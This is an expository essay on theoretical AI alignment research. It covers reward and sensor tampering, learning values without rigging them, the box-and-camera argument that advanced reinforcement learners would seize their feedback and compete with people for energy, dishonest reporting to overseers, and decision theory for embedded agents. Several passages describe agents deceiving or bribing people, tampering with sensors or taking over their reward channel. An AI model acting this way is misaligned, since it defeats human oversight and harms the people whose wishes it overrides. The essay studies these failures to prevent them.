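The theorem doesn't guarantee that the agent will never delude itself. It covers a single act, and if tampering has no downside, the agent is indifferent to it. Because of the word "direct", the theorem also doesn't rule out that an agent unsure of its utility function will distort the evidence about that function.

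It isn't enough for a utility function to depend on the state of the world, because the sensor is part of the world. Everitt and Hutter give a counterexample in which the utility of a state is the reward as distorted by the sensor:

U(i, d) = d(v(i))

Here v(i) is the undistorted reward, which is 1 if the agent has won and −1 if it has lost. Suppose the agent has a 60% chance of winning if it plays, but could instead forfeit the game and set its sensor to report a win.

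| Act | Utility based on the board | Utility based on the distorted reward |
|---|---|---|
| Play | 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Forfeit and fix the sensor | −1 | 1 |

Both functions assign utilities to states of the world, but the second one makes the agent behave just like a reward-seeker. The second function resembles the function U* we defined for the clip-making agent, which gave each world the estimate the agent would later compute in it.

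Everitt and Hutter also show that the theorem holds approximately when the delusion has a small effect on utility. If changing the delusion can alter the utility of any state by at most ε, the expected utility of each act is within ε of what it would be without any delusion. The agent will therefore never sacrifice more than 2ε of real value to tamper with its sensor. If ε is 0.01, the chess player would give up at most one percentage point of its chance of winning.

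To use the theorem, a designer has to write a utility function that depends on the board and hardly at all on the sensor. Everitt and Hutter warn that this may be very difficult if the agent represents the world in a form its designers can't read, as a neural network does.

### Pointing to an object in the agent's model

*The Pointers Problem* observes that people mostly care about the true state of things they have to infer, such as trees, cars and other people, rather than the light that reaches their eyes. To give an agent the goal of making people happy, a designer must specify which variables in the agent's model stand for people and which stand for their happiness.

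Hibbard proposed that designers supply descriptions for the agent to match with parts of its model. For example, if the agent is to keep John Smith healthy, its designers might provide his name, address and photographs. But the description may fit no part of the model, or several parts. In either case, the agent fails or keeps learning to try to find a match. Even after finding one, it may match the description to a different part of its model as it learns more.

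In their paper on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues show how improving an agent's model could reverse its goal. Suppose the agent is 90% confident that the world is in state 1 rather than state 2. The old model might record this belief as (0.9, 0.1) and the improved one as (0.1, 0.9). If the designers' reward function treats the first number as the probability of state 1, then after the update it will reward the opposite of what they intended, although nothing in the world has changed. An agent that foresees such a change may try to preserve its old model, while one that ignores future changes when it plans won't. Both kinds of agent may also seek out belief states that the reward function misinterprets.

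When an agent replaces its model of the world, the new model might not contain the objects its goal refers to. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, imagines an agent that learned classical physics and whose goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If it switches to a quantum model with no clearly defined atoms, it has no way to evaluate a state, which de Blanc calls an ontological crisis. An agent that cares only about its percepts avoids the crisis, because its possible percepts stay the same. But de Blanc rejects this solution, since designers care about the world and any reward signal is only a proxy for it.

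He proposes translating the utility function by finding the mapping between the two models that best preserves their predictions. In his test case, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four places and wants to stand at the right-hand end, then discovers there are five places. His program searched for a mapping under which each model could simulate the other as closely as possible. The best result of ten runs matched the ends of the two corridors, so the agent still wanted to stand at the right-hand end. This mapping matched the middle of the five places about equally to the second and third of the original four.

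This is the sensible answer for the right-hand end, but other goals would translate less neatly. If the agent had wanted to stand in the third of the four places, the same mapping would give a utility of 1 to the fourth of the five places and about 0.5 to the middle one. We can't tell from the mapping whether the designer would have been half satisfied with the middle. De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models.

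### Progress in 2025 and 2026

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, worked out when a concept in one model is certain to have a translation in another. Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂, but explain them with different hidden variables, called latents. Each latent fully explains the connection between the observations, so once we know its value, X₁ doesn't help us predict X₂. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice can be sure her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent he uses, if and only if she can work hers out from either observation alone.

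The temperature of a gas meets this condition. We can work out the temperature from any large chunk of the gas, and once we know it, observing one chunk doesn't help us predict distant ones. Both chunks contain this information, and Bob's latent must account for all the information they share, so his latent must contain it too. The condition is necessary because Bob could use X₁ or X₂ as his latent. If Alice's latent couldn't be worked out from either one, we couldn't translate it.

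If Alice is a designer and Bob is an AI system, the theorem identifies concepts that the system's model must contain in some form. If the theorem's conditions hold only approximately, so does its conclusion. But the theorem doesn't show where in the model to find the concept, and such latents don't always exist. Temperature is a favourable case because it shows up in the same way everywhere, whereas a person's private grief may not show clearly in any one part of the evidence.

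Other researchers study whether training can recover the variables that generate an agent's observations. *From Generalist to Specialist Representation* (2026) notes that unless the problem determines those variables, even infinite data and computation can't guarantee that a learned model reflects them. If the hidden variables follow a Gaussian distribution and certain other assumptions hold, a training method called LeJEPA recovers them up to a linear mixture. *DSReg* (2026) explains why this may not be enough. A household robot might have to slide a cup to the left without moving a nearby knife. Suppose one of its learned variables is the sum of the two objects' positions and another is the difference. Raising the sum by 2 without changing the difference moves both objects by 1.

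*DSReg* presents a method that provably separates the variables under Gaussian assumptions. *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models* (2026) finds that in a simple linear world, the learned variables may still be a rotation of the true ones. It adds that a model can learn what acts do only if its data include different acts in the same state. A survey, *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026), describes models that represent each object separately, which makes them easier to inspect and adjust than models that store everything in a single list of numbers. These results bring designers closer to having a variable for the cup, but someone must still identify it.

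A designer could skip this search if the agent answered questions about the cup honestly. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) shows why it is difficult to train an agent to do so. Suppose an engineer trains a system to say whether pieces of code are correct, and labels every training example accurately. The system may learn to report whether the code is correct, or to predict what the engineer would say. The two policies give the same answers in training, but differ on code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to notice.

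Friedl and colleagues prove that a training method that selects only for performance on the training examples may produce the system that predicts the engineer, even if the engineer makes no mistakes during training. If the engineer makes mistakes that the system can learn to predict, every fully capable system will predict the engineer. These results assume that the system and its designers use the same variables and that every question clearly refers to one of them, so solving the problem of pointing to the cup would not ensure honest answers about it. The impossibility result applies to methods that judge a system only by its behaviour, and Friedl and colleagues suggest also using evidence from inside the system. We may not yet know exactly what to look for there, since Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, still calls for precise definitions of an agent's goals and beliefs.

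*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) proposes a predictor that must state its reasoning about hidden variables in ordinary language, which would let people check which variables an answer relies on. According to the paper, this does not fully resolve the problem, because a process inside the network might produce coherent explanations while steering the answers that matter for safety.

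## An agent that is still learning what to value

Designers often can't write down a utility function for what people want, so they may instead build an agent that starts unsure which utility function is right and learns from what people say and do. Such an agent has credences about what is good as well as about the state of the world. Its estimate of its own success depends on both sets of credences, and it may be able to influence both. The estimate can be too high even when the agent knows exactly what it has done, because it may be wrong about whether people wanted it.

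### Dewey's formula

Dewey (2011), in *Learning what to value*, proposed an agent that considers many candidate utility functions at once. Write h for a complete history of the agent's acts and percepts, and u for a candidate. The agent chooses the act a that maximises:

Σ_h P(h | a) · Σ_u P(u | h) · u(h)

The inner sum scores a history by every candidate, weighting each as the evidence in that history would support. The outer sum averages these scores over the histories that might follow the act.

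Suppose a guest wants either tea or coffee, with equal probability. The agent makes good tea and poor coffee, so it can deliver 10 units of value if the guest wants tea and 4 if the guest wants coffee. The wrong drink is worth 0. If the agent brings tea without asking, the expected value is 1/2 × 10 = 5. If it asks, gets an honest answer and brings the drink the guest names, the expected value is:

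1/2 × 10 + 1/2 × 4 = 7

Dewey's formula values asking at 7 because it scores each history by the credences the agent would have in that history. An agent that scored everything by its present half-and-half mixture would value any cup of tea at 5 and any cup of coffee at 2. Asking would lead it to bring coffee half the time, so it would value asking at 3.5, less than bringing tea, and would not ask. This calculation leaves out that the agent will bring coffee only when the guest wants it. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, describes the same mistake with an agent that is unsure whether to bake a cake or kill people.

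### Rigging the answer

The agent might also be able to make sure the answer is "tea". Armstrong suggests an agent could ask leading questions, wait until people are tired, bribe or threaten them, or take over the communication channel and send itself the answer it wants. If the agent takes a rigged answer at face value, it will later be certain that the guest wanted tea and will estimate the value of its tea at 10. By its present beliefs, the guest still has an even chance of wanting coffee, so the plan is worth 5.

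| Act | Value by present beliefs | Expected later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Bring tea without asking | 5 | 5 |
| Ask honestly | 7 | 7 |
| Rig the answer to say "tea" | 5 | 10 |

Under Dewey's formula, whether the agent should ask or rig the answer depends on how the designer fills in P(u | h), where the history h includes the agent's own acts. If the agent conditionalises on everything in h, a rigged "tea" is no evidence about the guest. The agent's credence in tea stays at 1/2, rigging has an expected value of 5, and the agent asks honestly. The outcome rule and the estimate rule then agree, by the law of total expectation. But if the designer has written "whatever answer comes back is correct", the probability of tea under P(u | h) is 1 after a rigged "tea", and rigging has an expected value of 10.

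According to *Value learners and wireheading*, Dewey noted that an agent can't deliberately raise the probability of one utility function if its probabilities are well behaved. The essay adds that the danger returns when the updates come from people the agent can influence. It suggests testing a design by asking whether the agent would expect to gain by pressing a magic button that rewrites human brains. If the button made the guest want tea, the agent could deliver 10 units by the guest's new tastes without deceiving anyone about them. A designer who objects to this has to specify that the guest's original tastes count.

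The essay also gives a reason to doubt that Dewey's agent would keep its good properties in a practical, approximate form. An agent that looks only three years ahead might take out a loan that falls due after three years and plan to enjoy the money. But in two years it will foresee the repayment, so it has a reason now to stop its later self from worrying about the loan.

### Keeping the expected belief fixed

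One way to prevent rigging is to forbid any act that would shift the agent's beliefs about value in a predictable direction. Armstrong calls this principle "conservation of expected ethics". For every act a and every candidate u, the agent's expected later credence in u must equal its present credence:

E[later credence in u | a] = P(u)

An honest question passes this test. The answer will move the agent's credence in tea to either 1 or 0, but the average of those is still 1/2. Rigging fails because the agent knows in advance that its credence will become 1.

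Everitt and Hutter built this restriction into an agent that learns its utility function from rewards. For each state s and reward r, the agent has a credence B(r | s) that its sensor will report r and a credence C(r | s) that r is the true utility of s. Suppose it has brought tea, and C gives 1/2 to a utility of 10 and 1/2 to a utility of 0. If the sensor is working, B also gives 1/2 to each reading. If the agent has rigged the sensor to read 10, B gives that reading a probability of 1. The agent may choose an act only if B and C agree in every state the act might lead to.

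The restriction keeps the expected belief fixed because of how the agent updates. After seeing reward r in state s, it revises its credence in u by Bayes' rule:

C(u | s, r) = C(u) · C(r | s, u) / C(r | s)

To find the expected later credence, we multiply by B(r | s) and add up over r. Since B(r | s) equals C(r | s), the two cancel, and the remaining terms add up to C(u). The value of a permitted act is then:

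V(a) = Σ_s P(s | a) · Σ_u C(u) · u(s)

The reward no longer appears in this formula, so the agent has nothing to gain by changing what its sensor reports.

Without the restriction, the agent would behave like an ordinary reward-maximiser. Once it has seen reward r in state s, only candidate utility functions that assign s a utility of r remain, so its estimate of the utility is always r. In Everitt and Hutter's example, a chess agent assigns credence 2/3 to losing being worth −1 and 1/3 to losing being worth 1. The unrestricted agent loses on purpose and sets its sensor to report 1, which rules out the more probable candidate. The restricted agent values losing at 1/3 − 2/3 = −1/3 and tries to avoid it.

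The restricted agent can still learn. As Everitt and Hutter put it, deciding to look in the fridge shouldn't tell you there is milk inside, but seeing the milk should. The restricted agent also has no reason to resist learning, unlike an agent that scores the whole future by its current mixture of candidates and so tries to keep that mixture.

The guarantee has several conditions:

- B and C must agree whenever the sensor is working. The designer has to find a set of candidate utility functions, and starting credences in them, that make this true.
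- At least one available act must pass the test.
- The sensor must stay accurate unless the agent deliberately tampers with it. Otherwise the agent may learn the wrong utility function by accident.
- The agent performs one act and receives one reward. The theorem therefore doesn't cover asking the guest first and choosing a drink afterwards, and Everitt and Hutter leave longer sequences as an open problem.

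In return, the designer doesn't have to list the ways an agent could tamper with its sensor, or read the agent's representation of the world to see whether it has done so. Everitt and Hutter tested the idea in a toy world with 20 states and ten candidate utility functions. Two well-chosen states with working sensors were enough to recover the right starting credences. The ordinary reward-maximiser always went to a state where the sensor was stuck at the maximum, while the restricted agent usually had only states with working sensors to choose from.

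### Beliefs that pass the test and are still wrong

An act can leave the expected belief unchanged and still ruin what the agent learns. Suppose the agent swaps the guest's answers, so that it hears "tea" whenever the guest says "coffee" and the reverse. It will still hear "tea" half the time, so its expected credence in tea stays at 1/2, but it will always bring the wrong drink. (Everitt and Hutter say that a similar swap passes their test in the chess example. In fact it passes in the losing state only if the two candidates are equally probable, which they aren't there.)

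Armstrong found another gap, involving statements that mix facts with values. Suppose the agent will soon find out which drink it makes well, and knows a friend is about to say the guest wants the other one. If it listens, it will make the drink it makes badly, worth 4. If it avoids the friend, it will make the drink it makes well and value it at 1/2 × 10 = 5. Its expected credence in tea is 1/2 either way, so it passes the test even though it has a reason not to listen.

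Armstrong's solution applies the test separately under every possible fact. Given that the agent makes tea well, listening to the friend would reduce its credence in tea to 0, so the stricter test requires that credence to be 0 already. The agent then gains nothing by avoiding the friend. Armstrong says that it isn't clear how to build such an agent, and that the condition may be too strong to be useful.

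### When can an agent rig or influence what it learns?

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two conditions that a learning process might meet. In its example, a child who will become a banker or a doctor asks one parent which to aim for, and the parent's answer determines which one the child should aim for. The child can earn 10 under the banker's reward function but only 1 under the doctor's.

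A learning process gives a credence P(R | h) to each reward function R after each complete history h. It is "unriggable" if the average reward function the agent expects to end up with doesn't depend on its policy π. In other words, this sum is the same for every policy, from any point in the agent's history onwards:

Σ_h P(h | π) · Σ_R P(R | h) · R

The process is "uninfluenceable" if the agent is learning about something that its environment μ has already settled. There must be fixed probabilities P(R | μ) such that:

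P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) · P(μ | h)

Whether the child's learning process meets these conditions depends on what the child believes about its parents.

| What the child believes | Unriggable? | Uninfluenceable? |
|---|---|---|
| Mother will say banker, father will say doctor | No | No |
| Each parent is equally likely to say either, independently | Yes | No |
| The parents agree, and are equally likely to say either | Yes | Yes |

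In the second case, the child has an even chance of each career whichever parent it asks, so it can't make either career more likely by choosing whom to ask. But if the parents disagree, the career depends on which of them the child asks, and nothing in the environment makes one answer correct.

Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable, because its reward functions depend only on the environment and, by the law of total expectation, no policy can shift the agent's expected beliefs about the environment. The converse holds only in a weaker form. Armstrong and colleagues prove that for every unriggable process there is an uninfluenceable one, defined over a large enough set of environments, that gives the same expected reward function after every history. The agent's best behaviour is therefore the same under both processes.

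That equivalence does not guarantee the behaviour designers want. Suppose a chess agent will play white or black depending on a coin toss, with a reward for winning. Before the toss, it can swap the rewards so that it will be rewarded if its opponent wins. Each reward function still has a probability of 1/2, so the process is unriggable. The agent makes the swap because losing on purpose is easier than winning. By the theorem, some uninfluenceable process with different reward functions would lead to the same behaviour. Designers therefore also need the reward functions to be the ones they intended.

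Riggable processes can lead to wasteful behaviour. Suppose the mother will say banker, the father will say doctor, and asking the mother loses the child one point under either reward function. The child asks her anyway, because it expects 10 − 1 = 9 as a banker and only 1 as a doctor. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an unriggable process never leads an agent to choose a policy that is certain to do worse than another policy by every candidate reward function. For any riggable process, some relabelling of the reward functions leads the agent to choose such a policy.

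### What the answer would have been

Armstrong and colleagues can make any learning process uninfluenceable by basing it on what would have happened under a fixed default policy. An agent told to maximise whatever reward function is in an envelope an hour from now can write its own and put it there. If we instead tell the agent to maximise the function that would have been in the envelope had we never switched it on, it learns nothing useful from a message it wrote itself.

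The experiment used a small grid world with money for a banker, a stethoscope for a doctor and a penalty of 0.1 per move. The default policy was to go to the mother, so her answer counted as correct. The table gives each agent's average reward, measured against her answer.

| Parents' answers | Ordinary learner | Counterfactual learner |
|---|---|---|
| Mother says banker, father says doctor | Visits the mother, then takes the money: 9.5 | Goes straight to the money: 9.9 |
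| Both say doctor | Avoids both parents and takes the money: −0.1 | Takes the stethoscope: 0.9 |
| Each equally likely to say either | Asks the father, who is nearer: 2.45 | Asks the mother: 5.0 |

In the second row, the ordinary learner can predict that either parent would say "doctor". But its learning process changes its credences only after it asks, so it goes to the money without asking and values that trip at 4.9.

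For the tea-maker, the equivalent instruction is to bring the drink the guest would have named if the agent had not interfered. Rigging the answer would then destroy useful evidence without changing the goal. However, the designers must define the whole process in advance, including what counts as asking and who counts as a parent. Armstrong and colleagues accept that a process people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable. Designers who want to keep the power to correct the agent must therefore give up some protection against rigging.

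### The box and the camera

A learner can also be unsure whether its goal is the state of the world or the signal that reports it. Everitt and Hutter noticed that the set of candidate utility functions might include one that values the sensor reading itself. Every reading is consistent with that candidate, even if someone has tampered with the sensor. In 2022, Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argued that this ambiguity would make sufficiently advanced reinforcement learners dangerous.

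In The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, Cohen and Hutter explain the argument with a magic box that displays how good the world is, as a number from 0 to 1. A camera shows the number to an agent, and the agent receives that number as its reward. The agent could explain its past rewards by the number on the box or by the number the camera sees. The two have always been the same, so both hypotheses predict the data equally well:

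P(box | data) / P(camera | data) = P(box) / P(camera)

More data of the same kind will never change this ratio. The agent can tell the hypotheses apart only by making the numbers differ, for instance by putting a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. It will then record a reward of 1 whatever the box displays. This refutes the box hypothesis, and from then on the agent tries to control what the camera sees.

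The test can be worthwhile even if the agent thinks the camera hypothesis is unlikely. Suppose its credence in that hypothesis is 1%, it normally gets a reward of 0.6 per step, and it would lose one step's reward by testing if the box hypothesis were true. If the camera hypothesis is true, the agent gains 0.4 at every step. Over 1,000 steps, the expected gain is 0.01 × 400 = 4, while the expected loss is 0.99 × 0.6, or about 0.6. With these numbers, the test is worthwhile for any agent that looks at least 149 steps ahead.

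The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* gives the example of an agent that gets a reward when its camera detects a smile, so it glues a photograph of a smiling person to the lens. Like Ring and Orseau's reward-seeker with its delusion box, the agent would then try to protect its supply of reward. More energy would always help it guard the camera against people, asteroids or cosmic rays. Cohen and his colleagues conclude that it would outcompete people for all the energy on Earth.

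### Six assumptions

In a follow-up essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen restates the paper's six assumptions and considers how each might fail.

| Assumption | How it might fail |
|---|---|
| The agent forms hypotheses about its environment at least as well as people do | It never considers where its reward comes from |
| It weighs the costs and benefits of learning rationally | Its training keeps it close to imitating people |
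| It has no large initial bias against the camera hypothesis | It has only ever seen chess boards |
| The test is possible, and cheap according to both hypotheses | It plans only a short way ahead |
| If we can't find a theoretical reason why something is impossible, an agent with enough options can probably do it | Its designers seal it in a box with its operator |
| It can beat a weaker opponent whenever winning is possible | No agent ever becomes that capable |

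Cohen thinks that some advanced agents will break one of these assumptions, but many won't. Cohen gives only a 10% chance that at least one assumption will fail for every dangerously advanced agent run by developers who take no care to avoid the assumptions, and calls this figure optimistic.

The main dispute is whether such an agent would try to get reward at all. Some critics argue that training with rewards can produce an agent that pursues something else. Cohen agrees that a program could excel at chess by trying to win rather than trying to get reward. But an agent that has to master a series of unfamiliar video games must work out what produces reward in each one, and Cohen expects it to apply the same strategy elsewhere.

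A reader of Cohen's essay replied that forming a hypothesis doesn't provide a motive to test it. A monk may suspect that narcotics would feel better than any meditation and still refuse them because they would turn him away from his current goals, such as seeing other people smile. Cohen had already rejected a similar comparison with people, arguing that many human desires are innate, so people's indifference to some rewards is weak evidence about an agent that learns its goals only from reward.

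Even if Cohen is right about people, the video games show only that a capable agent must use reward as evidence of success, which it can do without wanting the reward itself. *Superintelligence 21* illustrates the difference with an agent whose owner sometimes says "friendly". A value learner treats the word as a clue to what its owner wants, while a reinforcement learner tries to hear it as often as possible. A value learner that understands cameras would learn nothing about its goal from the piece of paper, because it would expect to see a 1 whether its goal was the number on the box or the number the camera sees. It would keep its original credences in the two goals, and might still tamper with the camera if doing so barely set back the goal concerning the box. The test would settle what the goal is only for an agent that takes its goal to be whatever best predicts the rewards it records.

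Cohen doubts that other kinds of feedback would help, because an agent might also learn to control how people's choices or judgements reach it. Cohen also does not accept Everitt and colleagues' proposal that an agent should score the future with its present reward function. If that function takes observations as input, the agent can tamper with the observations, and Cohen argues that their remedy for this requires designers to give the agent a perfect model of the world.

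Cohen sees more promise in agents that plan only a short way ahead, which may lose more from the test than they could gain, and in agents that stop learning, which can't use its result. But short-sighted agents are no use for long-term projects, and Cohen expects most developers to want agents that keep learning.

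## An agent that must reason about its own choice

To compare two acts, an agent has to suppose that it performs each of them, although it will perform only one. This is easy for a program that treats its choice as open. But a program that can read its own code may be able to work out what it will choose. It must then determine what would happen if it did something its code never does.

Ordinary conditional probability gives no answer. If an agent is certain that it won't perform act a, then P(a) = 0, and its credence in an outcome o, given a, is:

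P(o | a) = P(o and a) / P(a) = 0/0

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) traces the difficulty to the agent being part of the world it reasons about. AIXI, Hutter's ideal learner, avoids this difficulty because it acts on its environment from outside, as someone playing a video game does by pressing buttons. For an agent inside its environment, its own choice is another fact about the world, which it may be able to deduce.

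### The five-and-ten problem

Suppose an agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money. It has its own code and the code of its simple world, which pays out whichever bill the agent takes. It spends a fixed time searching for proofs of claims of the form "if I take the 5, I get x, and if I take the 10, I get y", where x and y can be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof in which x is greater than y, it takes the 5. Otherwise it takes the 10.

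Demski and Garrabrant explain why this agent always takes the 5 if it has enough time to search, although one would expect it to take the 10. Let P be the claim "if I take the 5, I get 5, and if I take the 10, I get 0".

1. Suppose P has a proof that the agent can find in time.
2. The agent will find that proof, or another one that favours the 5, and take the 5.
3. It will get $5, so the first half of P is true.
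4. It won't take the 10. In formal logic, an "if" statement counts as true whenever its first part is false, so the second half of P is true as well.
5. P is therefore true.

So far, this shows only that P would be true if it had a proof. Löb's theorem, published by the logician Martin Löb in 1955, fills the gap. If a proof system can prove "if this claim is provable, then it is true", the system can also prove the claim itself. Writing □P for "P is provable":

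If the system proves □P → P, then it proves P.

The agent's proof system can reproduce the five steps, since they use only the two programs. It therefore proves □P → P, and by Löb's theorem it proves P. The agent finds this proof and takes the 5. "If I take the 10, I get 0" is then true because its first half is false. Thinking for longer wouldn't help, because the proof contains no mistake. Demski and Garrabrant call it a spurious proof.

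*Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* objects that this argument confuses "P is provable" with "the agent's search finds a proof of P". The objection is fair if the argument relies on the original Löb's theorem, which covers proofs of any length, because the agent's search has a time limit. Critch's *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives a version for reasoners with limited resources. According to *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026), if the system can prove, for all large k, that P is true whenever it has a proof within the limit k, then P does have such a proof once k is large enough. The agent therefore avoids the problem only if its search is short.

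The result also depends on how the agent uses the proofs. If it looks for short proofs first and acts on the first one it finds, it will take the 10, because the non-spurious proof is very short. But we could rewrite the world's program to pay the same amounts but be harder to predict, and the spurious proof might then be shorter. Vladimir Slepnev's *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* describes a case in which a malicious search program gives the agent a proof that is valid but spurious.

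An agent can avoid spurious proofs by not comparing acts. *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism* (Fallenstein, 2013) considers an agent that takes an act only after proving that the act will yield at least, say, $7. It then takes that act, so the first half of the "if" statement is true and the proof can't be spurious. However, such an agent settles for any act that is good enough. If we give it a fallback act and let it switch only to something provably better, spurious proofs become possible again. With the 10 as its fallback, it could spuriously prove that the 10 would yield $1 and switch to the 5.

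The same logic can help agents cooperate. Levine describes FairBot, a program that plays the prisoner's dilemma and cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will. When two FairBots play each other, a proof that both cooperate would lead both to cooperate. By Löb's theorem, such a proof exists, so they both cooperate.

### Supposing an act that never happens

A little uncertainty doesn't solve the problem. No agent can be sure that its hardware will work, and this makes the conditional probabilities well defined, but it doesn't make them sensible. Suppose an agent is almost certain to take the $5, and only a hardware fault could make it take the $10. After such a fault, it would keep the money only 30% of the time. The expected value of taking the $10 is then 0.3 × 10 = $3, so the agent takes the $5, as it predicted.

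**Logical induction.** A standard Bayesian agent gives every logical truth a probability of 1, so if it knows its own code, it knows what it will do. Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, gives probabilities to mathematical claims that an agent hasn't yet had time to settle. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) explains it through betting. The usual argument for the laws of probability is that anyone who breaks them will accept a set of bets that is sure to lose money. But a bookie who has done more calculation than you can always win your money, so logical induction requires only that your credences not be easy to exploit.

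This lets an agent be uncertain about its own program, but *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* argues that the agent still might not take the 10, because it never observes the results of acts it doesn't perform. If it wrongly expects the 10 to be worthless, it won't take the 10 and so won't find out that it was wrong.

Designers can force the agent to explore by making it take an unplanned act now and then. If it takes the other bill at random in 1% of rounds, it will discover the $10 bill's value after about 100 rounds on average. From then on, exploring costs it an average of five cents a round (0.01 × $5). The agent must not be able to predict when it will explore, or it could treat those rounds as a special case and learn nothing about the others.

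Even then, it learns only what happens when it acts unpredictably. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an applicant for a security guard job whose interviewer can read its program. The applicant might gain from a random theft, because the interviewer couldn't foresee it, but it wouldn't get the job if its policy were to steal.

**Defying proofs.** Slepnev's own remedies include "playing chicken". The agent first searches for a proof that it won't perform some act, and if it finds one, it performs that act immediately. A proof system that proves only truths can't contain such a proof, because the agent would make its conclusion false. This also rules out the spurious proof that taking the 10 pays nothing. The system can prove that taking the 10 pays $10, so if it could also prove that taking the 10 pays nothing, it could prove that the agent won't take the 10. (The first search has to be long enough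 to find that resulting proof.) The drawback is that the agent can't prove in advance what it will do.

An agent that instead performs any act it can prove it will perform is easy to manipulate. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) points out that if the agent could prove "I will take the 5", the statement would be true, so by Löb's theorem the agent can prove it. The same is true of any other act, and the agent will perform whichever one it first sees a proof for.

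**Treating the act as an intervention.** Causal decision theory supposes that the agent performs an act, without treating the act as evidence. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander, 2026) rebuilds decision theory on structural equations, which specify how each variable depends on its causes. To suppose an act, we replace the equation that produces it with a fixed value and leave the other equations alone. In the five-and-ten problem, the equation "payment equals bill taken" still holds, so taking the $10 bill pays $10 even if the agent is certain to take the $5 bill. The agent therefore needs a causal model as well as credences, and it must know which variable in the model represents its own act.

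**Functional decision theory.** An intervention on one act leaves any copies of the agent unchanged. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed functional decision theory in 2017 partly for such cases. It has the agent suppose that its decision procedure gives a certain output, wherever in the world that procedure runs. Suppose each of two identical programs can either keep $5 or have $10 sent to the other, which is a form of the prisoner's dilemma. If q is the agent's credence that its copy will send the money, an intervention gives:

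Keep: 5 + 10q

Send: 10q

Whatever the other program does, keeping is worth $5 more than sending. But an agent using functional decision theory supposes that both programs do the same thing, so it values sending at $10 and keeping at $5.

| How the agent supposes its act | Starts out certain it will take the $5 | Faces a copy of itself |
|---|---|---|
| Conditioning on the act | Can't value the $10 | Sends |
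| Forced exploration | Takes the $10 after trying it | Keeps |
| Intervention | Takes the $10 | Keeps |
| Functional decision theory | Takes the $10 | Sends |

The exploring agent keeps its money because the two copies explore at different times. When it tries sending, its copy is usually following its normal habit, so sending appears to lose $5.

Functional decision theory gives the most attractive answers in the table, but its method of supposing is the hardest to define. If a program outputs "5", then "this program outputs 10" is mathematically false, and most theories of "what if" don't cover mathematical falsehoods. It is also unclear how to treat programs that are similar but not identical. Demski and Garrabrant suggest that an agent's "logical control" should fall off quickly as similarity decreases, but ask how this would work.

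### Agents that predict themselves

An agent also needs to know what it will do later, because the value of an act often depends on what the agent does next. AIXI plans all its future acts. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023) defines Self-AIXI, an agent that learns to predict them instead. It has credences about which environment it is in and, separately, about which policy it is following. At each step it chooses the act with the highest expected value, assuming that its later acts will be the ones it predicts. It then adds the act to its history and updates its beliefs about its policy.

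Suppose Self-AIXI can go through one door for a guaranteed reward of 6, or through another to a further choice between rewards of 10 and 0. If it thinks it has a 50% chance of choosing the 10, it values the second door at 5 and takes the 6. Once it has seen itself take the larger reward often enough to put that chance at 90%, it values the second door at 9 and goes through it.

Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI's expected performance approaches AIXI's over time. The proof assumes that the policies Self-AIXI considers include its own, and that its choices meet a further condition, which Catt and colleagues find plausible but don't prove. They also tested practical approximations of both agents in five environments. The Self-AIXI approximation did better in three and equally well in two.

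The first assumption is difficult to satisfy because a program that predicts every policy in some class is usually too complex to belong to that class. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, solve this with a "reflective oracle", an idealised device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, show that without such a device, an agent that uses a standard universal predictor to predict both its acts and its percepts is not among its own hypotheses and fails to learn some sequences.

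Self-AIXI learns nothing about its environment from its beliefs about itself, so it would not treat its own choice as evidence about a copy's choice. Meulemans and colleagues give the agent a single set of credences about whole universes, each of which contains the agent. Its acts are then evidence about what similar agents will do, as in evidential decision theory, so it can cooperate with its copy. They do not use functional decision theory because they consider it hard to formalise for a sequence of choices.

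To avoid dividing by zero, Meulemans and colleagues require the agent to give every possible history some probability. The agent can do this by including among its hypotheses a universe in which everything happens at random. But the cosmic accident that made our agent undervalue the 10 also had a positive probability. *coherent care* describes the same danger for learning agents. An unlucky starting belief that some act is catastrophic can lead an agent to avoid the act and never collect the evidence that would correct the belief.

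### Approving a successor

Löb's theorem causes a different problem for an agent that wants to build or become a better agent. In 2013 Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied agents that perform an act only after proving that the act will achieve their goal. Suppose such an agent wants at least 100 paperclips and is considering a successor that uses the same proof system and rule. The agent can predict that the successor will run a machine only after proving that the machine will make 100 paperclips. To approve the successor, the agent must also prove that the machine will make 100 paperclips if the successor proves that it will.

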